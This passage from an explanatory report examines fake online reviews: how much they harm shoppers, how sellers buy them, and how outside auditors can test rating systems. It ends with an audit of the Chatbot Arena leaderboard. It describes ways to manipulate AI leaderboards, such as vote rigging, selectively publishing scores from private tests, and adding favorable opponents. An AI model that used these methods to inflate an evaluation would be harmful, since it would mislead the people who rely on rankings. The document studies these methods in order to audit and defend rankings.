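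A follow-up supports that second explanation. *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, an Open Forum article, reports that the psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai found that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions. People can therefore discount repetition, but only if they see that one set of opinions has a common origin and the other does not.

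Each review on a page has its own name and date, and reviews rarely cite a source, so two reviews written by the same chatbot look like accounts of two separate experiences.

Readers also tend to assume that reviews are genuine. In five experiments run between 2018 and 2023, Dezhi Yin, Samuel Bond and Han Zhang asked people to sort reviews into real and fake (University of South Florida, 2025). When the researchers told participants that half of 20 reviews were fake, participants still judged an average of 11.38 to be real. A precise warning can therefore bring people's overall estimate close to the truth, but it doesn't identify the fake reviews, and shoppers on a real site get no such warning.

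### A shopping experiment with fake reviews

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) measured how much fake reviews harm shoppers who believe them. The researchers asked 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to choose a type of product, browse a mock shop resembling Amazon, and pick one of five equally priced products. One product was better than the rest, three were average and one was worse. The researchers randomly chose who saw fake positive reviews of the worst product.

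The fake reviews made participants more likely to choose lower-quality products. The researchers estimated that shoppers got about 12 cents less value for each dollar spent than they would have from the products they would otherwise have chosen.

Some participants also received advice about fake reviews before they shopped, which reduced the loss by 44%, to a little under 7 cents per dollar. This is a substantial effect for a cheap intervention, but more than half the loss remained. Participants received the advice shortly before making a purchase, so the experiment can't show whether people would remember it a month later.

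People who shopped online more often were more affected by the fake reviews, perhaps because they rely more heavily on ratings. People who did not trust customer reviews were less affected. However, the best of the five products had genuine reviews, and a shopper who ignores reviews can't use them to find it.

The 12-cent loss should not be applied to all online spending, because every shopper in the experiment's fake-review groups saw a page where the worst product had fake praise, and equal prices removed a clue that might have exposed it. If one real purchase in ten involves a page like that, the average loss is 1.2 cents per dollar. The UK government's *Fake online reviews research* (2023), which also included a purchase experiment, estimated that fake review text harms British consumers by between £50 million and £312 million a year. The sixfold range reflects how much the estimate depends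 on assumptions about how often shoppers see fakes.

### What happened to products that bought reviews

Sellers who buy reviews hide the practice from customers. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) found these sellers recruiting reviewers in large private Facebook groups. The sellers promised to refund shoppers who bought a product and gave it five stars. Because the purchase was real, the review could carry the verified-purchase label.

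The researchers collected these offers by hand, then followed the products on Amazon and recorded their ratings, sales ranks, prices and advertising. This let them identify sellers who bought fake reviews without guessing from the wording which reviews were fake. The sample covers only sellers who recruited openly enough for the researchers to find them, but those sellers offered many kinds of products, including some that already had many reviews and high average ratings.

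*How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work* (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021), an article for managers, reports that the average number of new reviews rose from five to ten a week and that sales rank improved by 12.5%. Sales rank is a product's position in Amazon's list of best-sellers, so a 12.5% improvement would move a kettle from 800th place to 700th. The number of extra kettles sold would depend on how quickly sales fall from one place to the next.

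Sellers may cut prices or start advertising when they buy reviews, so a rise in sales does not prove that the reviews caused it. The researchers solved this problem by studying a period when Amazon changed its policy and abruptly, but temporarily, deleted many more reviews. Sellers who bought reviews just before or during this period gained much less from them, although they had presumably made the same other changes. The comparison showed that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

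The boost to ratings and review counts did not last. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for products that were new to Amazon. He and colleagues conclude that sellers use fake reviews mostly for low-quality products. If sellers had instead been using them to advertise good new products that had no genuine reviews yet, later customers should have been satisfied.

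When a seller stops buying fake five-star reviews, the share of one-star reviews rises partly because the fakes no longer dilute it. If a kettle gets five genuine reviews a week, one of them one-star, plus five fake five-star reviews, the one-star share is 10%. It returns to 20% when the fake reviews stop, without any additional complaints. A share that ends up higher than it was before the seller started buying reviews is a stronger sign of low quality, because it suggests that the fakes attracted customers who were then disappointed.

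Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, found that fake negative reviews pushed the targeted apps higher up the charts in Apple's App Store. One possible reason is that any review adds to an app's visible activity, which may matter more for an app that costs nothing to try than for a product people must buy first. By contrast, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) cites a claim from Capital One, an American bank, that fake negative reviews can reduce a business's trade by 25%. Both could be true in different markets, so a single figure for the effect of a fake review is not very useful.

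The same article reports Capital One's claim that fake reviews raise sales by 12.5% in their first two weeks. This looks like Proserpio and colleagues' figure for sales rank, with the word "rank" left out. If so, it doesn't measure sales.

### Believing false reviews and distrusting true ones

Fake reviews can also hurt shoppers who don't believe them. In *Promotional Reviews*, a study of hotel reviews, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) explain that some consumers believe the fakes and choose badly, while others come to mistrust reviews in general and so give too little weight to useful information from honest reviewers.

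Suppose many kettles display 4.6 stars. Three-quarters of them deserve that score, while the rest deserve 4.0 but have sellers who bought fake reviews. Shoppers can't tell them apart, so the best they can do is discount all the scores, including the accurate ones, according to how many they think are manipulated.

| Share of these kettles that shoppers think are manipulated | Quality shoppers expect | Error about honest kettles | Error about manipulated kettles |
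|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.60 | None | 0.60 too high |
| 25% (the true share) | 4.45 | 0.15 too low | 0.45 too high |
| 50% | 4.30 | 0.30 too low | 0.30 too high |

Shoppers whose beliefs are accurate on average still overrate every kettle with manipulated reviews and underrate every kettle with honest ones, so both harms occur together.

Too much suspicion can be worse than none. Suppose a shopper can choose between a kettle rated 4.6 stars and one at the same price that a friend has tested and that certainly deserves 4.4. A trusting shopper picks the 4.6-star kettle and, a quarter of the time, gets one that is 0.4 stars worse than the tested kettle, an average loss of 0.10. A shopper who thinks half of the 4.6 scores are manipulated picks the tested kettle and misses out on 0.2 stars three-quarters of the time, an average loss of 0.15.

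Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated the two harms on Amazon. They measured misinformation using products whose sellers they had observed buying fake reviews, and mistrust using a survey that asked shoppers how common they thought fake reviews were and rewarded accurate answers. They then modeled how shoppers judge quality from ratings they only partly trust, and how those judgments affect demand. The model let them simulate a market in which Amazon had stopped fake reviews.

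In the simulations in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, fake reviews made consumers worse off, and most of the loss came from misinformation. The fakes also moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and ultimately harmed the platform. The harm to the platform is reassuring in one respect, because a platform that earns a commission on every sale might otherwise have little reason to stop dishonest sellers from selling more.

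Mistrust hurts some honest sellers more than others. In the kettle example, it most hurts those whose kettles deserve their high scores, since shoppers subtract 0.15 stars because of what other sellers did. An honest seller whose kettle has a mediocre score may even gain, because better kettles no longer stand out as much. The seller of a new product could fare even worse than the seller of a high-scoring one if the new product has too few reviews to overcome shoppers' doubts.

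Gandhi and colleagues point out that both harms benefit consumers in one way, by strengthening price competition. When a 4.6-star rating no longer impresses buyers, the seller has to cut the price to attract them. A kettle with manipulated reviews that looks as good as an honestly reviewed one puts downward pressure on the honest seller's price. Shoppers recover part of their loss this way, but at the expense of honest sellers, who then earn less from making a good product. Over several years this could reduce quality, which would not show up in a model that treats the products as fixed.

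### When readers expect manipulation

Economists call the standard model of a market in which everyone knows that sellers inflate their scores "signal jamming". In the simplest version, every seller buys reviews that add 0.3 stars, and every reader subtracts 0.3. Nobody is deceived, but the sellers have still paid for the reviews. No seller can safely stop, because readers would still subtract 0.3 stars and take a kettle with an honest 4.4 for a 4.1.

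This result holds only if every seller inflates scores by the same amount. Real sellers differ in scruples, budgets and fear of being caught, so readers can subtract only an average, as in the table. If the sellers of the best products inflated their scores most, the gaps between products would widen and ratings might become easier to read. He and colleagues found that the products with purchased reviews were mostly of low quality, which suggests the opposite.

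Suspicion also limits how much manipulation pays. A kettle that deserves 4.0 stars gains 0.6 in shoppers' eyes if nobody suspects anything, but only 0.45 if shoppers expect a quarter of the 4.6 scores to be manipulated. If s is that share and shoppers estimate it correctly, the gain is

0.6 × (1 − s)

Sellers will keep joining in until the gain no longer covers the cost of the fakes, including the risk of punishment. If a gain of 0.3 stars is enough to justify the cost, manipulation spreads until half of the 4.6 scores are false. If the cost halves, so that 0.15 stars is enough, manipulation spreads until three-quarters are false. Cheaper fakes therefore make a high score less informative even when readers are perfectly rational. The dishonest sellers don't end up much richer, because the extra competition uses up their gains.

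Real readers probably correct less accurately than those in the model. Yin and colleagues' participants knew the exact share of fakes and still believed slightly too many reviews, and Akesson and colleagues' advice removed less than half of the loss. The model still explains why platforms can't rely on skepticism, which reduces the reward for a good reputation as well as the reward for cheating.

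### What people say they trust

Surveys in 2026 found both widespread trust in reviews and strong objections to fake ones. In January, 84% of more than 1,000 American consumers said they trusted online product reviews, according to Digital Commerce 360, and 33% said their trust had grown over the previous two years. Omnisend, which sells marketing software to online shops, commissioned the survey, and the research marketplace Cint conducted it. Digital Commerce 360 presents the result as rising trust, but this follows only if fewer than 33% had come to trust reviews less.

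Capital One research published in March reported that 82% of consumers had encountered fake reviews in the past year. If this figure and the figure for trust in reviews applied to the same people, at least 66% would trust reviews and also believe they had recently seen a fake one. Those beliefs can be consistent, since people can trust reviews in general and reject a few. But because people are poor at recognizing fakes, the 82% is better evidence of suspicion than of how many fakes people saw.

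Yelp commissioned a YouGov survey of more than 2,350 people who use reviews when deciding what to buy. *Nearly 9 in 10 Consumers Oppose AI-Generated Reviews, New Research Shows* (2026), BestLyfe Group's press release about the results, reports that 88% opposed AI-generated reviews and 83% would avoid a business if they learned it had fake or compensated reviews. Yelp requires reviewers to write their own text, so the answers support its existing policy. Respondents may also have been thinking of invented customers rather than people who ask a chatbot to fix their grammar.

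People's behavior is harder to summarize. Stated trust predicts it to some extent, since people in Akesson and colleagues' experiment who distrusted reviews were less affected by fake ones. But Yousif and colleagues' participants endorsed the right principle and then failed to use it. The 83% who would avoid a dishonest business can do so only if they find out that it is dishonest.

Yelp sometimes tells readers when it suspects a business of manipulating reviews, by placing a prominent "Consumer Alert" on the business's page, usually for about 90 days. WTXL's *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports that research at George Mason University suggests such businesses can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust. George Mason University (2026) says that work by Yi Cao, an accounting professor there, shows that getting caught on Yelp harms a business.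 These findings fit what people say in surveys, but they concern businesses whose manipulation has become public. The sellers studied by He and colleagues gained sales while their manipulation was still secret.

Omnisend's survey also found that 93% of respondents say they double-check AI recommendations before buying. Checking protects them less if they do it by reading reviews, which a language model may also have written. Omnisend's Marty Bauer describes "a kind of loop" in which people are skeptical of AI but depend on content that it can easily manipulate. People may also check less than they say. In the Trip.com experiment, AI summaries led users to put less effort into reading detailed reviews.

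Distrust of reviews can have causes other than fraud or AI. In a July 2026 commentary, Susan Mudambi and David Schuff describe three kinds of review that can't provide objective information: fakes, jokes and review bombing, in which many people post negative reviews as a protest (Temple University, *Can online reviews be trusted?*, 2026). Real people can write all three. Mudambi and Schuff argue that reviews still have value but that consumers, platforms and businesses need to evaluate them more carefully.

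### What language models may have changed

Most of the evidence on harm predates ChatGPT. Mayzlin and colleagues published their hotel study in 2014. Yousif and colleagues' experiments appeared in 2019, and He and colleagues studied a trade in which sellers paid people to post praise. Akesson and colleagues ran their experiment before ChatGPT's release but published it a year after. Yin and colleagues' experiments ended in 2023. None of these studies compares the size of the harm before and after language models became widely available.

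The total harm from fake reviews depends on how many purchases they influence and how much a shopper loses each time. There is little reason to expect machine-written reviews to have changed the loss per purchase much, because a bad product is just as bad whoever wrote the review. Shoppers are bad at recognizing machine-written reviews, but the older fakes in Akesson and colleagues' experiment also misled them.

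Language models may have increased the number of affected purchases by removing most of the cost of writing a fake review. But sellers in the Facebook groups spent more on refunds, which language models do not reduce. The effect should therefore be greatest on sites where people can post without a purchase, such as Trustpilot, where Lerman and colleagues found a small change after OpenAI released new models.

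Capital One's figures are more alarming. It says that 30% of online reviews are fake or not genuine, and that the number of fakes is growing 12.1% faster than the number of reviews overall. If so, and if each fake does as much harm as before, the total harm is growing too. But the 30% is about twice the Transparency Company's estimate for local services and well above most estimates for machine-written reviews, so the growth rate based on it deserves caution.

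Language models might also change whom fake reviews harm. If Lerman and colleagues are right that businesses use the models to attack competitors, more of the harm falls directly on honest sellers, and readers are particularly bad at spotting invented complaints. Publicity about AI could also make mistrust grow faster than the number of fakes. Gandhi and colleagues' finding that misinformation causes most of the harm reflects what shoppers believed when they were surveyed. If shoppers now suspect far more reviews than are actually fake, a larger share of the harm may come from their not buying good products.

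## How a rating system can be audited

Shoppers who doubt a rating can do little except trust it less, which also hurts honest sellers. An auditor outside the platform can test the rating. Every displayed score implies four claims: the reviewers exist and used the product, their opinions are their own, the score follows from their ratings, and the display did not create the agreement it shows. Each claim needs its own test because some can be true when others are false. Sitejabber's checkout ratings, for example, came from real people giving their own opinions, but those people had not yet received the product.

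### Whether the reviewers exist

Fake reviews can read like real ones, so *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) looks at who reviewed which products. It compares about 1,500 Amazon products, sampled from the Facebook recruiting groups in 2019 and 2020, with 2,714 competing products.

The researchers linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. An ordinary kettle gets its reviews from a few of Amazon's millions of customers, so it seldom shares reviewers with another kettle. Sellers who buy reviews draw on a much smaller pool of people, so their products form dense clusters. One useful measure was the clustering coefficient, which is high when the products linked to a kettle are also linked to each other.

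A classifier that used only such network measures caught 80% of the review buyers in a test sample and wrongly flagged 16% of the other products. One that used only the text of the reviews caught 56% and wrongly flagged 7%. Some of the flags counted as wrong may be correct, since a competitor could have bought reviews somewhere the researchers didn't check.

He and colleagues also tried the approach on 65,000 home and kitchen products without knowing which sellers had bought reviews. Software sorted the products into 20 groups, and two groups with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected review buyers. But the researchers' own classifier identified those suspected buyers, partly from the same network measures, so the two results were bound to agree to some extent.

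Outsiders can audit a rating system with public data. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, identified 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had independently observed. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products seen in recruitment campaigns. They estimate that about one in eight verified-purchase five-star reviews on Amazon in 2023 belonged to clusters that suggest coordinated recruitment. This estimate covers far more than the 100 clearest cases, so its error rate may be higher, and a suspicious cluster can include genuine reviews.

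Network tests miss fraudsters who use each account only once, which is cheap to do where people can post reviews without buying anything. A seller could also buy fake reviews for a competitor to get that competitor punished. He et al. therefore suggest that platforms make suspected products less visible in search instead of banning them.

An auditor can also compare a product's ratings across sites. If a kettle has 4.6 stars in one shop and 4.1 in another, the gap could reflect different customers or scoring rules. The auditor should subtract the usual gap between the two shops for similar kettles, and look for sudden rating changes in only one shop. This test fails if the seller buys reviews in both shops, or if both display the same reviews. A difference in filtering, like the one between Yelp and Google, can also look like fraud.

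### Whether the opinions are their own

The best evidence would be the star rating a customer chose before seeing a chatbot's draft, but only the platform can record that. An outsider can instead estimate how strongly reviewers' errors are correlated, using a separate panel. Comparing two halves of a kettle's existing ratings would not work, because an error that all reviewers share raises both halves equally.

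Suppose an auditor gives each of 100 kettle models to 50 people, who rate it after a month without seeing its score or using a chatbot. For each model, the auditor subtracts the panel's average from the plain mean of the shop's ratings. Let V be the variance of these 100 gaps, σ the standard deviation of individual ratings, and k the size of the panel. If every model has many ratings in the shop, the average correlation between reviewers' errors is roughly

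r = V / σ² − 1 / k

If σ is one star and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, r is 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07, so the effective number of reviewers can't exceed about 14. With only 100 models, sampling error means the limit could be anywhere between 10 and 20. The shop could print "4.6 stars from 2,140 ratings, about as informative as 10 to 20 independent ones" beside the score.

Such a label would describe kettles in general, not identify the one with forty copied reviews. It would also miss an error that raises every model's score equally, so the auditor should report the average gap too. If the panel's tastes differ from actual buyers' tastes, the difference will look like shared error. The panel also uses up 5,000 kettles, which makes the method impractical for cars.

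Peer prediction is a cheaper way to audit raters because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. It scores raters by how well one person's answers predict another's. In a common version, two raters gain credit when they agree about the same item and lose credit when one's answer on one item matches the other's answer on a different item. This penalty cancels the credit two raters would otherwise get for approving everything.

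Raters who all copy one chatbot defeat this method, because they agree about each item and vary their answers between items. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) correct for this by asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing raters' answers only across items on which the chatbot gave the same answer.

Suppose half of all kettles are good, and people and the chatbot judge them independently. People are right 80% of the time and the chatbot 70%.

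| Pair of raters | Ordinary score | Score after allowing for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge for themselves | 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 | 0.68 − 0.53 = 0.15 |
| Both copy the chatbot | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

The ordinary method ranks the copiers far above the honest raters, and the corrected one reverses the order.

Zhang and colleagues tested this correction on existing human labels by replacing some workers with simulated cheaters. When workers chose the better of two chatbot answers, a random genuine worker outscored a random cheater 85% of the time with the correction, compared with 70% under the ordinary method. When workers labeled hateful comments, the correction made little difference (85% versus 84%).

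The correction works best when the auditor uses the same model the cheaters copied from. With a different model, some of the cheaters' agreement remains and still earns credit. Raters who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's can defeat the method entirely. The test used models up to GPT-4, and newer models' ratings may be harder to distinguish from people's.

Peer prediction is also harder to apply to product reviews, because the workers in these datasets labeled dozens of items each, while most people who review a product such as a kettle own only one. It could help to check paid raters or very active reviewers, but not a customer who posts once. The method measures what people add beyond the chatbot rather than their accuracy, so if all human raters misjudge a hinge in the same way, they will still score well. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts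 peer prediction to score language models, where shared errors raise the same concern.

### Whether the score follows from the ratings

An auditor who has every rating and the platform's formula can recalculate the score and compare. With a secret formula, the auditor can sometimes work backwards, as *The weight of a review* did for Booking.com. Suppose a kettle has equal numbers of newer and older ratings, which average a₁ and a₂, and the shop displays a score of s. If only age affects the weights, a newer rating counts

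w = (s − a₂) / (a₁ − s)

times as much as an older one. For the made-up kettle from the start, whose newer ratings average 4.84 and older ones 3.88, a score of 4.6 gives w = 0.72 / 0.24 = 3, the correct answer. But a displayed 4.6 could be anything from 4.55 to 4.65 before rounding, which puts w between 2.3 and 4.1. Data from many kettles would narrow the range, although two different formulas may fit equally well.

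Recalculation can't detect ratings that were removed or never published. An auditor can find removals by saving the page daily and checking which reviews disappear. The auditor can also recruit real buyers who keep copies of the honest reviews they submit, then check whether the site publishes a larger share of the favorable ones than of the unfavorable ones.

An auditor should compare AI summaries with their source reviews. The auditor lists the topics and complaints in the reviews, counts how many people raised each, and checks which ones appear in the summary and in what tone. A simple overlap score is not enough because it counts an omitted complaint about electric shocks the same as an omitted complaint about color. The auditor also needs the exact reviews the model received, because the page may have changed since. If a second language model does the reading, it may overlook the same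 things as the first, so people should read at least a sample.

### Whether the display creates the agreement

Testing whether seeing a score influences people's ratings requires randomly varying who sees it. A shop could hide the score on the rating form from a random half of buyers. If their ratings differ from the score by 0.90 stars on average, and the other buyers' ratings differ from it by 0.72, seeing the score brings ratings a fifth closer to it on average.

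This underestimates the total effect, because both halves probably saw the score when they chose the kettle. The shop could also shuffle the order of kettles in a small share of searches, as Expedia did with hotels. If a kettle gets 80% of sales when it is listed first as usual and 50% when the order is random, its usual position accounts for 30 percentage points.

Both experiments need the platform's cooperation. Muchnik and colleagues added random votes with a news site's help, but an outsider who did so without that help would be falsifying the ratings under audit.

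### An audit of Chatbot Arena

One of the most detailed public audits of a rating system concerns AI models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors, turns these votes into scores. If two models have strengths a and b, the first should win with probability

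eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

On the scale Arena displays, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It also used about 5,800 contests collected from the site to identify models that companies were testing under anonymous labels. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. A company could try many versions and publish the score of only one. The paper also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while the official list of retired models included 47.

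Exposure was uneven too. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of contests, whereas models from the startup Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. Companies whose models appear more often collect more of the visitors' requests, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from visitors' requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly.

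In their most direct test, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different labels. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test several versions. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the training result doesn't show a gain with human voters. It added that the two scores for the same model differed by no more than chance would explain.

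The operators are right that chance could easily produce a gap of 17 points, if the published margins are the usual 95% intervals. Each score would then have a standard error of about 11 points. But a company that can test several versions and pick the highest score benefits from this noise. With 27 equally good versions, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

That advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. LMArena estimated that it would be about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes and would then fall towards zero. Singh and colleagues give much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed, so the simulation is weak evidence of the effect's size.

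Even after new votes, a company keeps the advantage of having chosen the version that visitors really do like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, because it helps companies find their best models. The programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply did not address the unpublished scores, from which people could learn how well a company usually does. The audit is right on this point, because a reader who sees one score can't know whether it was a company's only attempt or its best of 27.

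Both sides have a commercial interest. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which submits models to the site. Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks, and this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts some of the audit's recommendations. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, and it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies can still test several versions of a model and receive the results privately. Arena releases only a fraction of the votes. Outsiders may be able to use this data to check the leaderboard's arithmetic, but they can't use it to count the versions that companies withdrew. Arena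 nevertheless says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the data it releases.

False votes can change a ranking even when the arithmetic is correct. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first, although the top two were both versions of GPT-4 and almost tied. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), moving a model by one place took fewer than 1,000 votes. Models with few votes were the easiest to move, as are new products with few ratings.

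An attacker first has to recognize the unnamed models, and with more than 190 in the pool, each appears in only about 1% of contests. But *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) showed that votes in contests without a chosen model can also change its ranking, because its score depends on its opponents' scores.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) combined several such tricks on about 100,000 real votes for 55 models. Besides casting false votes, they tried adding copies of models that the favored one usually beats and writing requests in a language it handles unusually well. Each method raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and together they raised one by up to 45. The results show why an auditor needs to know which accounts cast which votes. They come from simulations, some with false votes equal to a tenth of the total, and aren't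 evidence that anyone has done this.

Arena also uses machine judgment in one of its newer rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that since 12 October a language model has decided whether an AI agent's failed commands were the agent's own mistakes. Arena has therefore disclosed this use of machine judgment, at least to people who read the changelog.

### Who can get the data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives researchers two ways to obtain data. They can ask a platform for publicly accessible data, or apply to a national regulator for access to internal data. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough.

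The article covers only platforms whose monthly users make up at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Booking.com, Zalando, AliExpress, Temu and Shein among them. A specialist review site with fewer users has no such duty, even if it dominates its field.

According to the European Commission (2025), researchers who want public data must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study "systemic risks" as defined in the Act. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, which under the Act include consumer protection. A study of fake reviews across a whole shop could qualify, but a dispute over one kettle's score probably would not. The independence rule excludes detector companies such as Pangram.

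Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data under Article 40 since October 2025, but none of the almost 50 requests had led to access by 20 May 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Even a successful request yields only records. Article 40 does not oblige a platform to run an experiment, so a request can't settle whether a display creates agreement.

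The same law requires the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments, along with reports by outside auditors, whom the platforms pay. Scott and Jahangir, who have helped make these documents searchable, call them legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). The auditors check how platforms handle risks such as illegal content and harm to children, so a shop could pass its audit without anyone recalculating a star rating.

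Platforms also publish figures of their own choosing, such as Google's count of the reviews it blocks or removes. Outsiders can't verify that count without seeing the reviews themselves. A rise could mean more fakes, better detection or more genuine reviews caught by mistake.

### An audit plan for kettles

In this illustrative plan, the shop and the thresholds are invented, but the network test uses the error rates that He and colleagues measured on Amazon. The auditor, not the shop, draws a random sample of 400 kettles and publishes the thresholds before collecting any data. An acceptable shop has about a 1% chance of failing each of the four statistical tests, so its chance of failing at least one is no more than about 4%.

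| Test | Sample | Result that counts against the shop | Chance of detecting a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 400 kettles | 96 or more flagged | 79% if sellers bought reviews for 15% of kettles |
| Stars requested before or after a chatbot's draft | 2,340 buyers in each group | A significant difference in average stars | 80% if the difference is 0.1 stars |
| Copies of genuine reviews kept by recruited buyers | 400 favorable, 400 unfavorable | Significantly fewer unfavorable reviews published | 84% if the shop publishes 95% and 88% |
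| Recalculated score | Every rating of the 400 kettles | Any score that the shop's rule does not reproduce | Near certain if the records are complete |
| Score hidden or visible on the rating form | 2,340 buyers in each group | Ratings significantly closer to the score when it is visible | At least 80% if they are 0.1 stars closer |

The network threshold allows for 5% of kettles to have sellers who bought reviews, since no shop can catch them all. At that level, the classifier would flag about 77 of the 400 kettles, mostly by mistake. If it flags 96 instead, correcting for detector error gives an estimate of (0.24 − 0.16) / (0.80 − 0.16) = 12.5%, or 50 kettles. The auditor could criticize the shop because this estimate is above 5%, but should not publish a list of suspects, because only about 40 of the flagged kettles would have sellers who bought reviews and the other 56 would have honest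 sellers.

The result also depends on error rates measured earlier at another shop. If the classifier wrongly flagged 20% of this shop's kettles with only genuine reviews, instead of 16%, the same 96 flags would imply that only 6.7% of all the kettles had bought reviews. The auditor should therefore first test the classifier on kettles from this shop whose review history is known, including some whose sellers were caught recruiting reviewers.

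Outsiders could run the network test and follow the recruited buyers' reviews without the shop's help. Recalculating the scores requires the shop's internal records, and the two experiments with buyers require changes to its website. If a shop refuses these three tests, the auditor should report them as not run rather than failed, and should not certify the score based on the other two alone.

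## What platforms do, and what has been shown to work

An audit can show that a score misleads shoppers, but only the platform can fix it. Platforms check who may post, delete suspicious reviews, penalize the businesses behind them and label text that software wrote. They mostly report these efforts as counts, such as the number of reviews they deleted. A count shows how busy a platform was. Judging whether a measure works requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, and few studies offer one. (Advice to shoppers has passed such a test, although in Akesson and colleagues' experiment it removed less than half of the harm.)

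### Checking that the reviewer is a customer

The best evidence on purchase verification comes from *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014), which compared two travel sites. Tripadvisor let anyone with an email address review a hotel, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at that hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a room and leaving a credit card record.

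A hotel's ratings could differ between the sites just because the sites attract different travelers, so the researchers looked at which hotels had the most to gain from cheating. A hotel benefits from false complaints about the hotel next door, but not about one across town. An independent hotel with a small owner also risks less than a chain, whose other hotels would suffer if one were caught. For each of 2,931 hotels, the researchers subtracted the share of one-star and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on Tripadvisor, then checked whether the difference was larger for hotels with a competitor within half a kilometer.

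The gap was 4.7 percentage points larger for hotels near an independent competitor than for isolated ones. For a hotel with 120 reviews, the average on Tripadvisor, that is about six extra negative reviews. By a similar comparison of five-star reviews, an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner.

The evidence for fake complaints is stronger than for fake praise. Tripadvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's customers do, which would produce extra five-star reviews without fraud. When the researchers accounted for each hotel's age, class and location, the effects of its own ownership on five-star reviews shrank by about half. The extra complaints at hotels near an independent competitor did not shrink, and it is hard to see why Tripadvisor's users would dislike a hotel for being near an independent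 one.

Mayzlin and colleagues conclude that verification limits fake reviews. They inferred the fakes from patterns in the reviews, so they could estimate only differences between types of hotel, not the total number of fakes on Tripadvisor. They also point out that verification has a drawback, since Expedia, which required it, had far fewer reviews.

Verification can make a score less accurate by reducing the number of genuine reviews. Suppose a hotel deserves 3.7 stars and genuine ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. An open site has 113 genuine reviews and seven fake fives, while a verified site has 30 genuine reviews and no fakes. The fakes raise the open site's score by 0.08 stars, and random variation adds a typical error of 0.11, for a combined error of about 0.14. The verified site's typical error is 0.22 because it has so few reviews. It becomes more accurate than the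 open site only if the hotel buys more than about 20 fakes. Verification therefore helps most with heavy cheating, and with products that would have plenty of reviews anyway. Even then, a verified buyer can post a chatbot's opinion or give five stars in return for a refund.

Proof of personhood is meant to stop one operator from posing as many people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one digital credential. Its holder could prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are, and websites could not use the credential to link a person's accounts. World, the best-known existing system, issues credentials after scanning people's irises.

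If a review site allowed one account per credential, an operator who wanted forty fake customers would need to borrow credentials from forty people. At $5 each, that would cost $200, a real obstacle on an open site, where the text of forty reviews costs a fraction of a cent. The rule would add little in a shop that already verifies purchases, because a seller who refunds forty $30 kettles is already spending $1,200 and recruiting real people. It also would not stop forty credentialed people from posting the same chatbot's verdict. Adler and colleagues argue for a design but do not measure its effect on reviews.

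### Deleting reviews

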